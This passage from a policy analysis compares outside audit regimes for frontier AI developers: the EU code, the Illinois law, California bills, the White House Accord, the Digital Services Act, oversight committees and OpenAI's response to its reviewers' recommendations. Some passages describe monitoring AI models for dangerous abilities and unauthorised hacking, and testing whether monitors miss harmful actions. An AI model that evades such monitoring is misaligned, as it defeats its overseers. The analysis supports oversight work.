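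The evaluators supply test results and don't have to judge the developer's conclusion. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must explain whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision to go ahead. This duty to answer is mild, because a developer could comply by writing that the input made no difference. The law behind the code has more force, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

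### Illinois from 2028

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third American state to regulate the largest AI developers, after California and New York. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois went significantly further than the other two by requiring an independent audit. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

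Under the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes, but may insist that the auditor read the material on site and take no copies. The report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, explain the method, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

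The audit covers compliance with one section of the act, and the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied". That section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could therefore examine a statement like Anthropic's August claim that research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, even though a compliance audit would seem to exclude the question of whether the risk assessment is right. Anthropic's statement was accurate, which would be a good defence, but the auditor would have been entitled to see the private estimate and ask about the wording.

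The act is also slightly inconsistent about what its audits are for. It lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This sounds broader than the audit Illinois requires. How broadly auditors read their task may depend on how the state's attorney general interprets it.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agency in charge and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so Illinois officials may routinely know less than the AI Office does. The auditor must make recommendations where appropriate, but the act does not require the developer to adopt them or explain why it won't.

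Under the act, it is an offence for a developer to fail to follow its own framework or to make misleading statements. A bad audit is not itself an offence, but it can give the attorney general evidence of either. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. The publicity would probably cost them more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

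### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither requires a yearly outside audit. California's law requires a developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but the developer may lawfully report that it involved none.

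In September 2026 California added two laws about evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts whether the state should compel the most advanced developers to host evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The group will also advise on whether to define an adequate AI audit. It was due to report in November 2026.

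The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. It is still at an early stage but has some support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. Government testing before release remains voluntary. EY describes an executive order that formalises the opportunity for such testing, and agreements from May 2026 under which several developers give a Commerce Department centre early access to their models.

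### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

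Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). An independent committee of the board will receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

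This review covers whether the company's controls work as well as whether staff followed procedures, so an auditor who finds that the monitoring misses harmful actions should report a failure even if staff followed every procedure. METR did roughly this when it tested Anthropic's monitoring in March. But working controls don't prove that the remaining risk is low, and the auditor has no duty to give an opinion on that risk.

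The fourth layer also contains a stronger promise about bad findings than the Illinois act, since the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes them. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has, because none of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's report. The companies can also choose very different auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document sets no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also fails to define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualification rules, but her description of the gap is accurate.

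The table compares the instruments. It includes the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms rather than AI models, because the Act has the most developed duty to answer audit findings.

| Instrument | Who must take part | What outsiders examine | Who picks them | Start | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | The model, through tests | The developer | 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | A summary, where necessary | The developer explains to the AI Office how the input informed its decision |
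| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the act | The developer | 2028 | A redacted audit report | The attorney general may sue over a violation |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Large developers | No compulsory audit | – | 2026; 2027 | The developer's own documents | – |
| California SB 813, AB 1405 | Evaluators and their organisations | – | – | Signed September 2026 | A registry of evaluators | – |
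| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether controls work | The company | Signed September 2026 | No duty to publish | A board committee ensures repairs |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Compliance, including with the duty to assess risks | The platform | 2023 | The audit report and the platform's reply, with redactions | The platform adopts each recommendation or justifies refusing it |

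None of the instruments for AI models requires an outside reviewer to state whether the developer's conclusion about risk is right. Anthropic's own framework sometimes makes such a review compulsory, but the company or its trust decides when.

### The Digital Services Act's duty to answer

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, to assess every year how their services could cause systemic harm, for example to elections or to children. At least once a year, each platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. The auditor can't have provided the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

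The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. In the last two cases, the auditor must add operational recommendations and a recommended timeframe. The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" explaining how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must justify the refusal and say what else it will do about any breach the auditor found. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the published versions, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full ones. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

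This procedure leaves the decision with the company, which usually knows its own systems best, but legally requires it to reply. Even a weak reason is more useful to critics than no reply, because they can quote and test it. If the company gives a false reason, the Commission has something specific to investigate.

Platforms published the first round of reports in late November 2024 and the second a year later. Negative overall opinions were common in the first round, but a platform receives one if it fails on any single obligation, so a well-run platform with a defective form can get the same grade as a badly run one. To tell them apart, readers have to look at the findings on each obligation. In some reports the auditors gave no opinion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, though readers probably had most reason to want an opinion on those.

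It is too early to credit the audits with making platforms safer. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, followed an investigation it had opened in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit. The auditors, many of them from large accounting firms, also had little precedent for judging whether a platform had assessed a risk to elections diligently enough, which was harder than checking whether it had a complaints form.

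The cycle is also slow for AI. The first platforms came under the rules in late August 2023, so readers could not learn of a failure in the first week until 15 months later. Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, so it could publish two to five more reports in that time. An AI version would need to start with each major risk report rather than on a fixed date. However, the one-month deadline for a reply seems short enough to copy.

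### Escalation to boards and trusts

When no law requires managers to answer a finding, a reviewer can take it to someone with authority over them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee both have such authority, but in different forms.

The trust's main power is to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The directors it has chosen include the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. There is no public sign that it has used its power to require an outside review, or that it has opposed a release. Because it normally sees a risk report only after management has approved it, it is better placed to demand a correction than to prevent a mistake.

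OpenAI's committee can intervene more directly. Under an October 2025 agreement between the company and California's attorney general, it can require safeguards or halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press the following month that he could not say whether it had done either, because its proceedings are confidential.

Confidentiality makes sense for the details of a dangerous capability, but less sense for the number of times the committee has intervened. Without that number, outsiders can't distinguish a committee that has never needed to act from one that wouldn't act even if it needed to, or from one that acts often and effectively. OpenAI could publish how many findings from outside reviewers reached the committee in a year, how many the committee told management to act on, and how many management had dealt with. None of these figures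 would help an attacker or a competitor.

The committee will receive the complete findings of Transluce's pilot, so if Transluce publishes a serious finding and OpenAI changes nothing, readers will know that the committee had the evidence. Readers can't make the same check for findings about internal-only models, because Transluce can't publish them.

### OpenAI's reply to 22 recommendations

OpenAI has already published something close to an audit implementation report, though no law required it to. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that anyone could download and modify. Because the company can't recall such a model once people have copies, it first trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It concluded that even this version did not reach the capability level that its safety framework calls "High".

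OpenAI asked a small group of outside experts, including METR, to review the method. They received an early draft of the research paper and some unpublished details, and questioned the paper's authors for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 as urgent. OpenAI reported the outcome in the models' system card.

| Recommendations | Made | Acted on | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
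| Urgent | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 11 |

OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations, including 75% of the urgent ones but only 20% of the rest. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that took the reviewers' priorities seriously and had limited time. OpenAI made some substantial changes, such as adding training data on fixing faulty laboratory procedures, creating a new test of that skill with answers the model could not have seen in training, and replacing an outdated virology test.

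OpenAI also gave reasons for rejecting the three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted it to test more widely what the model could do with many attempts at each task. OpenAI did this for only some of the tests, and replied that its existing results suggested it would learn little from doing more. That reason is useful because an expert can dispute it. OpenAI gave no individual reasons for the other eight refusals. A rule like the one in the Digital Services Act would have required it to justify all 11 refusals.

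The timing mattered as much as the reply. The experts commented before the release, when OpenAI could still improve the tests or keep the weights private, whereas most of METR's reviews of Anthropic came weeks or months after publication. The case is a limited model for others because OpenAI chose the reviewers, decided what counted as acting on their advice, and wrote the account of what it had done with it. METR later published its own summary of its review, so readers don't depend entirely on OpenAI's version. The review was also limited to a method, and the reviewers did not have to agree that releasing the models was safe.

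### Cost, box-ticking and early standards

Audits take money and staff time that companies could spend on making their models safer. Desai warns that if the process is too expensive, smaller developers won't be able to take part. This is a good argument against applying the same rules to everyone, and lawmakers have mostly accepted it. Illinois exempts companies below its revenue threshold, and the EU code lets smaller signatories submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. For larger companies, the expense is modest. If an audit cost $5 million, a hypothetical and probably high figure, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. Qualified reviewers are scarcer than money, and a compliance audit that occupied METR's staff for months could leave them less time to examine a developer's conclusions.

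A more serious worry is that legally required assessments become box-ticking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. This can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Haddon-Cave's criticism of safety-case audits supports this view. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replies that companies can also run voluntary tests for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

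Both are probably right about different companies. A legal duty may make a cooperative developer like Anthropic more guarded, because its answers could be used in an enforcement case. But voluntary review doesn't work on a developer that refuses it, and the developers with the worst grades in the Future of Life Institute's index seem the least likely to volunteer. A law can reduce the first problem by setting a minimum and leaving developers room to do more. It can also require judgements that are hard to reduce to a checklist. Illinois does a little of this by requiring a "detailed assessment" of a developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

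The objection that standards are premature is strongest where the science is young. OpenAI cited the lack of standards for embedded evaluations when critics complained about its pilots. If a 2024 law had named a particular test, developers might now have to run it even though every strong model gets nearly full marks. The EU code avoids this by asking for "state-of-the-art" methods. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for the safety of advanced models, so the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what a proper audit is.

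Waiting also has a downside, because without a default requirement for outside assessment, there may never be enough evaluators to develop good standards. interface argues that such a requirement gives new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market. According to Finland's foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Demand may therefore grow faster than the supply of skilled evaluators.

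Many of the requirements missing from the instruments do not depend on the science. A legislature can require reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, and developers to publish the reviews and answer each recommendation within a month, without knowing the best test for deception. The Digital Services Act already has all three rules, and Illinois could add the third to its law before the first audits begin in 2028.
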